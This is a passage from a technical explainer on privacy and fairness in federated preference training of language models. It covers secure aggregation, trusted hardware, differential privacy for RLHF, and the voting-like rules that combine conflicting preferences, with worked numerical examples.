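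FedAvg needs only the weighted total of the clients' updates. *Secure aggregation* is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server this total and hides each client's contribution.

Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 hold the numbers 4, −1 and 6. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. Clients 1 and 2 agree on 7, clients 1 and 3 on −3, and clients 2 and 3 on 5. In each pair, the client with the lower label adds the mask to its number and the other subtracts it.

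| Client | Holds | Effect of the masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | + 7 − 3 | 8 |
| 2 | −1 | − 7 + 5 | −3 |
| 3 | 6 | + 3 − 5 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The server receives 8, −3 and 4. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel in the sum and the server gets the correct total of 9.

In practice, a client masks each number in its update separately. It first rounds the numbers to integers, then adds the masks within a fixed range that wraps around like a clock, so each masked number is equally likely to be any value in the range. For a weighted average, each client multiplies its update by its number of comparisons before masking it, and also sends that number under a mask. The server then divides the total of the weighted updates by the total number of comparisons.

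When a client drops out, the masks it shared with other clients no longer cancel. If client 3 loses its connection before sending anything, the server adds 8 and −3 and gets 5, although clients 1 and 2 hold a total of 3. The extra 2 comes from the masks they shared with client 3. In the standard protocol, which Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published in 2017, each client prepares for this before the round by splitting the key to its masks into pieces and giving one piece to every other client. A large enough group of clients can combine their pieces to recover the key, though a single piece is useless. If client 3 disappears, the others send their pieces to the server, which works out the missing masks and subtracts them.

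This creates a new risk if client 3 was only slow. Once the server knows client 3's masks, it can unmask a late message by computing 4 − 3 + 5 = 6. Each client therefore adds a second mask of its own and splits that mask's key into pieces too. The other clients reveal the pieces for a client's shared masks if it dropped out, or for its own mask if it finished, but never both. If too few clients remain to recover the keys, the server must abandon the round.

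Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that 1,024 clients, each sending about a million 16-bit numbers, would send 1.73 times as much data with the protocol as without masking. Most of the increase comes from making each number long enough to hold the sum across all clients. The masks add almost no traffic, because each pair of clients exchanges only a short key and generates the long mask from it.

Computation grows faster. With 1,000 clients and an adapter of 4.2 million parameters, each client must generate about 4.2 billion random numbers. Later protocols reduce this by pairing each client with only some of the others. For 20 hospitals, the computation is minor even without that improvement.

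Secure aggregation also relies on the server being honest about who is taking part. Gilbert's (2022) thesis, *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, describes how a malicious server could group a real client with fake ones. If the server secretly runs clients 2 and 3, it knows the masks 7 and −3 and can recover client 1's number from its message as 8 − 7 + 3 = 4. Gilbert argues that people who don't trust a server with their data have no reason to trust it not to do this.

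That objection is strong if the operator is determined to cheat. But an honest operator may later be hacked or receive a court order for its records, and with secure aggregation it has no individual updates to lose or hand over. Fake clients are also much harder to add unnoticed among 20 hospitals that know one another than among a million phones.

### Designs that need more than a total

Secure aggregation works well for designs in which the server only adds things up. Some methods from the previous section need more.

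| Design | What the server uses | Does plain secure aggregation fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Federated DPO and FedRLHF | The total of the policy updates | Yes |
| FedBis | The total of the selector updates | Yes |
| Votes | The number of votes for each answer | Yes |
| FedBiscuit | Each client's loss on every selector, then a total for each selector | Not for grouping clients |
| Group scores with adaptive weights | Each group's own scores | No, though a plain average would fit |
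| MoR | Router updates, then one client's score for each answer | Only for training the router |

Clustering and adaptive weighting treat clients differently according to their preferences, but secure aggregation hides how those preferences differ. The methods designed to help people with unusual preferences are therefore often the hardest to combine with secure aggregation. Hiding updates also makes it harder to screen for attackers.

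Some designs can be adapted to work with masked messages. In FedBiscuit, each client already downloads every selector, so it could choose the best one itself. It could then upload a message with a section for each selector, filled with zeros except in the section for the one it trained. The server could use the masked totals to update every selector without seeing which client chose which. With three selectors, this would triple the size of each upload. The server could also no longer keep the groups equal in size, because it does that by comparing clients' losses.

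The groups would also have to be large. If only one client trains a selector in a round, the total for that selector is just that client's update. This could easily happen in Wu and colleagues' experiment on summaries.

Adaptive weights can work if each client can calculate its own. A client with a high loss could multiply its update by a larger weight, then mask both the result and the weight before sending them. This does not work for a rule that has to compare clients, such as one that gives extra weight only to the worst-served group.

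### Trusted hardware

The alternative is to let a protected machine see the individual messages. Some processors can run a program in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Before sending anything, a client asks for an attestation, a statement that identifies the program running inside and is signed with a key built into the chip. If the program is the one the clients agreed to, the client encrypts its messages so that only that program can decrypt them.

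The program can do anything with the messages that ordinary software could. It can group clients by their losses, give more weight to a badly served group or check for suspicious updates, and then release only the resulting model. Clients don't need to exchange masks, and if a client drops out, the program leaves it out of the calculation.

In return, the clients have to trust the chip's manufacturer and design, as well as the program. That trust has sometimes been misplaced. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from Intel server chips using a device attached to the machine's memory. With such a key, an attacker can fake the statement that clients rely on. This matters particularly in federated learning, because the party the clients want to keep out often owns the machine.

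Hardware is a more natural choice for FedBiscuit or adaptive weighting, while secure aggregation is more natural for plain averaging because the server needs only a total.

### The total can still leak

Even if individual messages stay perfectly secret, the total is still exposed, and a total over a few clients does little to hide their individual numbers. In the example above, client 1 can subtract its own 4 from 9 and learn that the other two clients' numbers add up to 5. If client 2 shares its number with client 1, they can work out client 3's number exactly.

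A client may not need a partner to recover other clients' text. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one participant compares the shared model before and after a round, removes its own contribution and reconstructs sentences from the remainder. In a test with four other clients, each holding 32 short pieces of film reviews, the attacker recovered 100 of the 128 exactly and produced no false ones. In another test, it recovered all 32 email excerpts, which were up to 48 tokens each. Under secure aggregation, the server has the same total of the clients' updates, so it could attempt the same attack.

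Spreading the text over more clients did little by itself to protect it. With 512 sentences in total, the attack recovered 43% when they came from 64 clients and 41% when they came from four. Recovery depended more on the total amount of text, and it approached zero as that amount grew much larger.

The attack also works fully only on models with a particular internal layout, such as GPT-J, and is less accurate on others. The clients in the tests trained the whole model rather than an adapter. The attacker also needs two successive versions of the shared model, which a phone that takes part once may not have, unlike a hospital that takes part in every round.

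Shrikanth and colleagues also tried two defences. Clipping, which limits the size of an update, made no difference, and the attack still recovered 100 sentences. Every level of random noise they tried reduced exact recovery to zero. But they counted only complete sentences in that test, and Kalikman and colleagues recovered parts of texts despite small amounts of noise.

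## Adding differential privacy and counting its cost

*Differential privacy* limits how much any attack can reveal, including attacks not yet invented. Without this guarantee, noise that defeats one attack may fail against another. Differential privacy reduces accuracy, by an amount that can often be calculated in advance.

The definition compares two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in a single record. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $E$ of possible results,

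$$P[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

When $\delta$ is 0, an epsilon of 0 means that every result is equally likely whatever the record contains, so the result reveals nothing about it. With an epsilon of 1, no result is more than 2.7 times as likely under one dataset as under the other. Somebody who thought a patient equally likely to have chosen answer A or answer B could become at most 73% sure of the choice after seeing the result. The limit is 52% for an epsilon of 0.1, 95% for 3 and 99.97% for 8, so the formal guarantee at an epsilon of 8 is very weak. A $\delta$ above 0 allows a small chance, often one in 100,000, that the limit fails.

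Two rules make the definition practical. Anything computed from a private result without using the data again is just as private, and when several results draw on the same record, their epsilons add up.

Differential privacy limits only what a result reveals about a particular record. A differentially private survey can still show that most members of a congregation keep a religious fast, and people may then draw conclusions about a member who never took part.

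### What to protect, and where to add the noise

What the guarantee protects depends on what counts as a record. Under *label privacy*, the two datasets differ only in which answer somebody preferred, and the prompt and both answers count as public. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) uses label privacy because prompts often come from a collection that is already public. Label privacy suits voting, where the server writes the question and both answers.

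Hiding only which answer a person preferred does not suit hospitals whose patients write the prompts, because the prompt itself can expose a patient's diagnosis. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who has early-onset Parkinson's disease and asks about changing drugs. The prompt contains no name, but few people fit the description. Cho and Sun therefore protect the prompt, the answers and the choice together.

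A record can be one comparison or everything one person contributed. If a patient makes 20 comparisons about the same illness, protecting each one separately is not enough, because the other 19 can still reveal the illness. *User-level* privacy protects all 20 together. When the clients are hospitals, the protected unit could be a patient, a doctor or the whole hospital.

Either the clients or the server can add the noise. A client that adds noise before sending anything is protected from the server too. If the server adds the noise, the clients have to trust it with their true data. They can avoid this with secure aggregation, where each client adds a small share of the noise and the server sees only the noisy total.

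### Randomised response

The simplest way for a client to protect a label is randomised response, which Warner proposed for surveys in 1965. The client reports the true choice with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and the opposite choice otherwise. With $\varepsilon = 1$, it reports the true choice 73.1% of the time.

Suppose 70% of people prefer an answer that helps patients keep a fast. The share of reports in favour of it will be about 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.269 = 59.2%. The server knows how often clients flip their choices, so it can undo the bias:

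$$\frac{0.592 - 0.269}{0.731 - 0.269} = 0.70$$

Dividing by 0.462 also more than doubles any random error in the reported share. With 1,000 people and no privacy, the estimate would typically be off by 1.4 percentage points. Randomised response raises that to 3.4 points, and the server would need about 5,400 people to bring it back to 1.4.

| Epsilon | Chance of a true report | A true 70% appears as | People needed for the same precision |
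|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 51.0% | 477 times as many |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 54.9% | 20 times |
| 1 | 73.1% | 59.2% | 5.4 times |
| 2 | 88.1% | 65.2% | 1.9 times |
| 4 | 98.2% | 69.3% | 1.1 times |

The number of extra people needed also depends on how much people agree. With an epsilon of 1, getting the same precision as without noise takes 4.7 times as many people when opinion is evenly split, but about 20 times as many when 95% agree, because answers from a nearly unanimous group vary little before noise is added.

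Training a reward model is harder than estimating a share, because each comparison may have its own prompt and answers. If the server trains on the noisy labels as though they were true, the 70% preference produces a reward gap of 0.37 instead of 0.85. Chowdhury and colleagues correct the loss itself. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of a true report, and let $\ell(A)$ and $\ell(B)$ be the ordinary losses for a choice of A or B. A report of A then contributes

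$$\alpha\,\ell(A) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(B)$$

and a report of B contributes the same with A and B swapped. If the person really chose A, the average contribution is

$$\alpha\,[\alpha\,\ell(A) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(B)] + (1-\alpha)\,[\alpha\,\ell(B) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(A)] = (2\alpha - 1)\,\ell(A)$$

The terms in $\ell(B)$ cancel, leaving the ordinary loss multiplied by a constant. With enough data, the reward model therefore learns what it would have learned from the true labels.

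### Why noise at the server costs less

Suppose the server sees all 1,000 true votes and adds noise only to the total. One person can change the total by at most one vote, so for an epsilon of 1 the noise can be as small as 1.4 votes. That moves the estimated share by 0.14 percentage points, far less than the 1.4 points of sampling error.

Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the same difference holds for reward models. They assumed that a fixed language model turns each answer into $d$ numbers and that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Learning the weights from $n$ comparisons without privacy gives an error of about $\sqrt{d/n}$. Noise at the client adds roughly

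$$\frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

while noise at the server adds roughly $1/(\varepsilon n)$, multiplied by a factor that grows with $d$. Client noise therefore increases the error by the same proportion however much data there is, whereas the cost of server noise fades as the data grow. With 10,000 comparisons and an epsilon of 0.1, and ignoring constants and $d$, the ordinary error is 0.01, client noise adds 0.095 and server noise adds 0.001. Chowdhury and colleagues also showed that no other method could avoid the cost of client noise, apart from constant factors. In their simulations, which used up to 10,000 artificial comparisons, noise at the client did more harm than noise at the server, as the theory predicts.

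In *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, Chen and Tan (2024) studied how quickly a method can find the best answer to each prompt on a fixed list. They found that adding noise at the server to keep labels private doesn't change the rate once the dataset is very large. Finding the best answer is easier than measuring every reward, since small errors often don't change which answer ranks first.

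What matters in the end is the policy. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, analysed policies trained on randomised labels with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Randomised response shrinks the effective number of comparisons to

$$n\left(\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\right)^2$$

They tested this on a language model with 1 billion parameters and 38,821 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. According to the formula, those comparisons are equivalent to about 97 comparisons without privacy at an epsilon of 0.1, about 2,300 at 0.5 and about 22,500 at 2. The win rates on held-out comparisons at those three settings were 53.0%, 55.4% and 60.7%. The starting model scored 53.8%, and DPO without privacy scored 70.4%.

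With 2,313 test comparisons, chance can move a win rate by about a percentage point, so only the model with an epsilon of 2 clearly improved on the starting model. The gap between the private models and DPO overstates how much privacy lowered performance, because the private models also used a different training method. Wu, Thareja and colleagues did not report a run of their method without noise.

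### Polling phones about synthetic messages

Apple uses a relative of randomised response on phones, which it describes in *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*. Apple wants artificial emails that resemble real ones, so that it can train and test features such as email summaries without collecting anybody's mail. The method works as follows:

1. A language model writes many synthetic messages on different topics, such as an invitation to play tennis.
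2. Apple converts each message into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that captures features such as topic, language and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have opted in to sharing analytics.
3. Each device computes embeddings for a few recent emails and finds the synthetic message closest to them.
4. The device reports its pick with noise, and Apple learns which messages the devices pick most often overall.
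5. Apple can write variations on the popular messages, perhaps replacing tennis with football, and poll devices again.

Apple also polls devices about the prompts people use to create custom emoji. A device reports whether it has seen a particular phrase, but sometimes sends a random reply instead. Apple adds enough of this noise that hundreds of people must use a phrase before Apple can discover it.

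This shows that noisy polling works on ordinary phones, but the polls measure which synthetic text resembles users' own data, not what users value. Someone who gets many curt messages from a manager may hate that style. Learning preferences would require asking people which of two summaries they like better. The phones could report those votes with the same kind of noise.

### Protecting a person who makes many comparisons

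The calculations so far cover the privacy of a single comparison. Suppose a phone holds 20 comparisons on the same question, and its owner wants an epsilon of 1 for all of them together. Epsilons add up across comparisons, so each one gets an epsilon of 0.05, and the phone reports each choice truthfully only 51.2% of the time.

When opinions are split almost evenly, the information in a report is proportional to the square of the gap between the probabilities of a true and a false report. One comparison that uses the whole privacy budget gives 0.462² = 0.214. The 20 comparisons that share the budget give a total of 20 × 0.025² = 0.0125, about one seventeenth as much. A more careful calculation of the total privacy loss than simple addition would recover some of the lost information, but not most of it.

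The phone would do better to report either one randomly chosen comparison with the full budget or its owner's majority answer. Either way, the server receives one well-protected bit instead of 20 nearly random ones.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) showed in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that if each person makes $m$ comparisons and splits their privacy budget among them, the error of randomised response grows in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. But the theoretical minimum error for any method that protects all of a person's comparisons together shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. Extra comparisons should therefore help if the method combines each person's data before adding noise.

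### Clipping and noise in federated averaging

Federated averaging already combines each client's comparisons into one update. To make it private, the system needs a limit on how far any update can move the model. It *clips* each update, which means scaling it down if its length exceeds a limit $C$:

$$\text{clip}(u) = u \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert u \rVert}\right)$$

Then it adds up the clipped updates, adds random noise in proportion to $C$, and divides by the number of clients.

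In the earlier example, three hospitals changed a parameter by +0.10, −0.10 and +0.40. A limit of 0.20 shrinks the last update to +0.20 and lowers the plain average from 0.133 to 0.067. The hospitals count equally here because weighting them by their amounts of data would let some exceed the limit. If the noise added to the total has a typical size of 0.20, the noise on the average is 0.067, as large as the average itself. With 1,000 phones, the same noise on the total would change the average by only 0.0002. If the phones' owners did not trust the server, and each phone had to add noise of that size to its own update, the noise on the average would be 0.0063, about 32 times as much.

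The noise needed for a given epsilon grows with the number of rounds, since every round uses up some of the privacy budget. Choosing clients at random reduces the noise needed, because a client reveals nothing in the rounds it isn't chosen for.

Larger models receive more noise in total, because the system adds it to every parameter separately. With noise of typical size $C$ on each parameter, the whole noise vector for an adapter with 4.2 million parameters is about 2,050 times as long as the largest permitted update. For a model with 2,000 parameters, it would be only 45 times as long. Even if 1,000 clients all sent the largest permitted update in the same direction, their sum would be shorter than the adapter's noise vector in that round. Training can still work, since the noise partly cancels over many rounds while the clients' shared direction builds up.

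User-level privacy is thus much more realistic for many phones training a small model than for 20 hospitals training a policy. If the hospitals need to protect only individual patients, each can clip and add noise within its own training, where the noise is spread over thousands of comparisons instead of 20 updates.

Zhang and colleagues reduced the noise further for cases where each person contributes many comparisons. Averaging over many comparisons brings most people's gradients close together. Their method discards outliers and adds noise in proportion to the spread of the rest, rather than to a fixed clipping limit. The server must see everyone's true gradients. With 50 comparisons per person and an epsilon of 3, the method needed noise of 0.46, compared with 1.18 for ordinary clipping.

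The experiment used a summarization task with 1,800 users, who each supplied 50 comparisons, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. With an epsilon of 8, which gives a very weak formal privacy guarantee, the trained 2-billion-parameter model beat the starting model 63% of the time. With a stricter epsilon of 3, it won only 39% of the time, so preference training made it worse.

### Making only the reward model private

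Cho and Sun add noise only while training the reward model. Training the policy doesn't use the comparisons directly, so it needs no added noise.

Clipping also works better for reward models than for policies. A policy's gradient contains the term $\nabla \pi / \pi$, which can become very large when the policy gives an answer a tiny probability. A private system has to clip such gradients, which distorts training. For their reward model, Cho and Sun freeze a language model and train only a weighted sum of its outputs. If those outputs have length at most $L$, no comparison can produce a gradient longer than $2L$, so a clipping limit of $2L$ leaves every gradient unchanged.

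In *Vision Paper*, Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) raise the related concern that, in DPO, the signal left after subtracting one answer's gradient from the other's may be small compared with the privacy noise. They present this as a reason to expect trouble, and say it is unknown whether large models tolerate the noise as well in preference training as in ordinary fine-tuning.

For Cho and Sun's method, the gap between the resulting policy and the best possible one is at most about

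$$\frac{d}{n} + \frac{d}{n^2\varepsilon^2}$$

where the second term is the cost of privacy. It is smaller than the first once $n$ exceeds $1/\varepsilon^2$, or 100 comparisons for an epsilon of 0.1, ignoring constants. This is the same pattern as with server noise on labels, although here the noise protects the prompt and answers too.

They compared the method with private DPO and with a version of RLHF that adds noise at both stages. All three started from Gemma-2B and trained on 32,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. The table shows how often each method ranked the preferred answer higher on 8,000 held-out comparisons.

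| Method | Epsilon 0.5 | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| RLHF with noise at both stages | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| Private reward model only | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the first two methods learned very little. The private reward model did better, and relaxing its privacy hardly changed the result. Cho and Sun explain that the frozen language model, rather than the noise, probably limits the reward model's accuracy.

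The comparison is imperfect because private DPO and two-stage RLHF trained adapters with many more parameters and were scored by the total probability they gave each answer, which also depends on the answer's length. Scores for ranking existing answers also don't measure how good a policy's new answers would be. To turn the reward model into an assistant, Cho and Sun have the original language model write several answers and let the reward model pick one. In their example, when asked for an executive's phone number, the system gave an invented number if it chose from two or four answers and refused if it chose from eight or more.

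Simulations test the policies more directly because the true rewards are known. With 1,000 comparisons, an epsilon of 1 and a strong penalty for leaving the starting policy, Cho and Sun's method closed 57% of the gap between the starting policy and the best one, while private DPO produced a policy worse than the starting one. With a medium penalty, the two methods tied. With a weak penalty and only 100 comparisons, private DPO did better.

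This design fits FedBis well. The clients could train the shared selector with clipping and noise, and the server could then use it to train a policy of any size without further privacy loss. The noise would also limit what the selector, which every client receives, reveals about the training data.

### What privacy costs small groups

Average accuracy can hide larger losses for some groups. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) found that training with clipping and noise lowered accuracy much more for underrepresented groups. A model that classified gender from photographs was already less accurate for black faces than for white ones, and private training widened the gap. They found the same pattern in models that classified the sentiment of text.

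Noise alone makes estimates less accurate for small groups, because there are fewer people to average over. If 70% of a group prefer one option, randomised response with an epsilon of 1 gives an estimate that is typically off by 1 percentage point for 10,000 people and 11 points for 100 people. With 100 people, the server can barely distinguish the preference from an even split. Apple's requirement that hundreds of people use a phrase has a similar effect, since it protects people with rare interests by keeping those interests out of the results.

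*SoftAdaClip* (2025) reports that clipping can also pull the average gradient towards the majority, because minority groups often have larger gradients, which clipping shrinks more. This could also happen when a reward model learns preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, and let $q$ be the model's predicted chance of A. Each choice of A pushes the reward gap up with strength $1-q$, and each choice of B pushes it down with strength $q$. The two sides balance at $q = 0.7$, because 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7. If every push is clipped at 0.3, the minority's pushes shrink from 0.7 to 0.3, and the two sides balance only when $q$ reaches about 0.87. More data will not correct this overestimate of the majority's share.

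The method that Zhang and colleagues propose treats people whose gradients lie far from most others' as outliers. It drops anyone who has fewer than half of the sampled users nearby, so if a tenth of users form a separate cluster, it can discard all of them and train on the rest. If the cluster contains 30% of users, the method would probably fail its own test for agreement and stop. Zhang and colleagues did not test either case. How often they would occur depends on how far apart the groups' gradients are.

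Later work supports the general finding. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) traces the harm mathematically to weaker features in some groups' data, heavier clipping and imbalance in group sizes. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) checked subgroups across ten versions of six common datasets. Differential privacy reliably reduced membership inference. Some groups kept acceptable accuracy, but accuracy for others, often underrepresented ones, fell almost to chance.

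The harm is not inevitable. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) describes work by de Oliveira and colleagues, who noticed that earlier studies had reused settings, such as the learning rate, that were chosen for training without privacy. When they chose settings for private training instead, the extra harm to some groups did not always appear. But trying out settings on private data uses some of the privacy budget. Another remedy is to keep the clipping limit from falling too low during training. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) reports that this improved results for the worst-off groups.

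Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that classify images, text or personal records, where the groups do not disagree about the right answer. Clipping probably affects a group with opposing preferences more, because its gradients stay large while the model favours the majority. Checking for this requires measuring the model's accuracy separately for each group. If those measurements must also be private, they will be noisiest for the smallest groups.

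## Choosing the rule that combines conflicting preferences

Clipping can accidentally tilt a model towards the majority. The *aggregation rule*, the formula the server uses to combine what clients send, can tilt it much further, and somebody has to choose one even when there is no noise. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training losses already act as aggregation rules, often without anybody examining them as such.

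### Whose values the weights count

Take a question about keeping a religious fast during an illness. Answer A tells the patient to stop fasting, answer C explains how to keep the fast as safely as possible, and answer B sets out both options. Three groups of people score the answers from 0 to 1:

| Share of people | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
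| 10% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

FedAvg weights each client by its number of comparisons. If everybody makes the same number, the result is an average over people, and A wins with 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.0 = 0.63. But if people in the smallest group make ten comparisons each and everybody else makes one, that group supplies more than half of the comparisons, and C wins. C also wins if each group counts equally.

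| What counts equally | Weights of the three groups | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each comparison, with heavy users in the smallest group | 32%, 16%, 53% | 0.33 | 0.48 | **0.63** |
| Each person | 60%, 30%, 10% | **0.63** | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Each group | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.37 | 0.50 | **0.63** |

These are averages of scores, whereas FedAvg averages parameters. The two match if the clients train a model with squared-error loss to predict their scores, because the prediction that minimizes this loss is the weighted average of the scores. Training on comparisons is more complicated, as explained below.

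Weighting each client by its number of comparisons makes statistical sense when clients agree about what is good, since a client with more data can compute a more reliable update. When clients disagree, this weighting gives some people more say only because they use the assistant more.

Weighting clients equally solves this on phones, where a client is usually one person. Each group's influence is then proportional to its size. This has the appeal of one person, one vote, but a 60% majority can get its favourite answer while a 10% minority gets one it scores at 0. Among hospitals, equal weights instead make a doctor at a small hospital count for more than a doctor at a large one.

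Weighting groups equally favours small groups. In the example, each person in the 10% group counts six times as much as each person in the 60% group. The result also depends on how people are grouped. If the server divided the largest group into three regional groups of 20%, each with the same opinions as the original group, the equal average would be 0.62 for A, 0.54 for B and 0.38 for C, so A would win instead of C.

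### Protecting the worst-served group

Another approach is to judge an answer only by the group that likes it least. A and C each score 0 with some group, while B's lowest score is 0.4, so B wins, although it is nobody's favourite.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models. It shows that a single reward model averages the groups' preferences, weighting each group by its share of the feedback. It also proves a lower bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best policy for a given group. The bound rises with how distinctive the group's preferences are and with the share of feedback that comes from other groups. For equally distinctive groups, it is 2.25 times as large for a group that provides 10% of the feedback as for one that provides 60%. In one experiment, most raters wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted concise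 ones. After ordinary RLHF, the model wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness.

MaxMin-RLHF learns several reward models instead of one. It alternates between matching each person to the reward model that fits them best and retraining the models. It then trains the policy to raise the expected reward of whichever group is worst served, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. FedBiscuit trains its selectors with a similar alternation, but MaxMin-RLHF uses pooled data.

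A policy can vary its answers, so it can reach a better compromise than always giving B. If it gives B 82% of the time and C 18% of the time, the 60% and 10% groups both average 0.49 and the 30% group averages 0.59. *MPO* (2025) shows that this max-min goal is the same as maximising a weighted average under the least favourable weights. Here the weights are 45% for the largest group, 55% for the smallest and zero for the one in between. The rule therefore ignores the preferences of any group that isn't among the worst served.

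The case for this rule is strongest when a bad answer does real harm, such as medical advice that a religious minority cannot follow. But the rule gives even a tiny group a veto. If a few people formed a fourth group and scored B at 0, all three answers would have a minimum of 0, and the server would have no basis for choosing among them.

The rule also assumes that a score of 0.4 means the same thing in every group. Reward models trained on comparisons don't guarantee this, because the training depends only on the gaps between rewards. Suppose the largest group's reward model produced 1.5, 1.1 and 0.5 instead of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.0. It would predict the same comparisons, but the worst-off rule would now pick C. Averaging would still pick the same answer, since the shift raises every answer's average equally, but it gives more influence to groups whose scores are more spread out.

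### Rules between the average and the minimum

The server can also choose a compromise between the average and the minimum. Park, Liu and colleagues proposed a family of rules in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) that combines the scores $r_1, \dots, r_N$ of $N$ groups with a log-sum-exp formula:

$$\text{Agg}_\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

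The result approaches the lowest score as $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity and the highest score as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. At $\alpha = 0$, the rule is defined as the plain average.

| Alpha | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | B |
| −5 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.22 | B |
| −1 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.53 | C |
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.63 | C |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.88 | C |
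| Infinity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | A and C tie |

A negative alpha gives groups that score an answer low more influence over its combined score. At −5, the group that scores C at 0 has 98% of the influence over C's combined score, so small changes in the other groups' scores for C would barely affect it.

Negative values also favour evenness, so moving a little score from a well-served group to a badly served one raises the result, whereas with positive values it lowers the result. At the extreme, the maximum rule gives a high score to an answer that one group loves even if everyone else hates it, which is hard to defend for a shared assistant.

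Unlike the worst-off rule, a moderate negative alpha takes every group into account, but someone still has to choose its value. In the example, the winner changes from C to B at an alpha of about −1.3, and no calculation can show whether a value above or below that is fairer.

### Why one reward model behaves like a Borda count

All these rules start from scores, but people usually provide comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons ranks answers by *Borda count*, an old voting method that ranks candidates by how often each beats the others. The proof assumes that the comparisons cover all pairs evenly and that the model can give any answer any reward.

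The loss function explains why. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of people who prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$. When the Bradley-Terry loss is at its lowest, every answer $a$ satisfies

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$, and the right side is the number $a$ actually gets, both counted as shares. A higher reward means more predicted wins, so answers with more actual wins must have higher rewards.

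In the fasting example, suppose people always choose the answer they score higher. The 60% group ranks A above B above C, and everyone else ranks them in reverse. A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 50% and C wins 40%. The reward model therefore scores A highest, as the average over people does.

The two can easily disagree, because these comparisons don't measure how strongly people feel. If the 60% group scored the answers at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.0, it would make the same choices and A would still win. But the average score across everyone would be 0.21 for A and 0.39 for C.

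Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average scores from comparisons like these. In their example, an assistant helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grants less, which hurts low-income students much more than it helps the majority.

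A Borda count also depends on which other answers are in the data. Suppose the server adds answer D, a clumsier copy of B that everyone likes slightly less. B beats D every time, so B's share of wins rises from 50% to 67%, while A's stays at 60%. B now wins, although nobody has changed their opinion of A or B. In a federation, the server cannot easily check for near-copies because it never sees the comparisons. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) credits Procaccia and colleagues (2025) with showing that reweighting the loss can prevent near-copies from changing the winner.

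Borda counts can also reward people for misreporting their preferences.

A reward model can reveal hidden disagreement if it predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on HH-RLHF, where some people had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25.1% of these prompts. Judging each answer by the bottom of its predicted range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This method resembles the worst-off rule but doesn't require anyone to define the groups.

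### When the model overrules everybody

Real reward models compute rewards from features of the text, so they cannot give every answer whatever reward would fit best. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested such models against two standards from social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everybody prefers one answer to another, it should rank higher.
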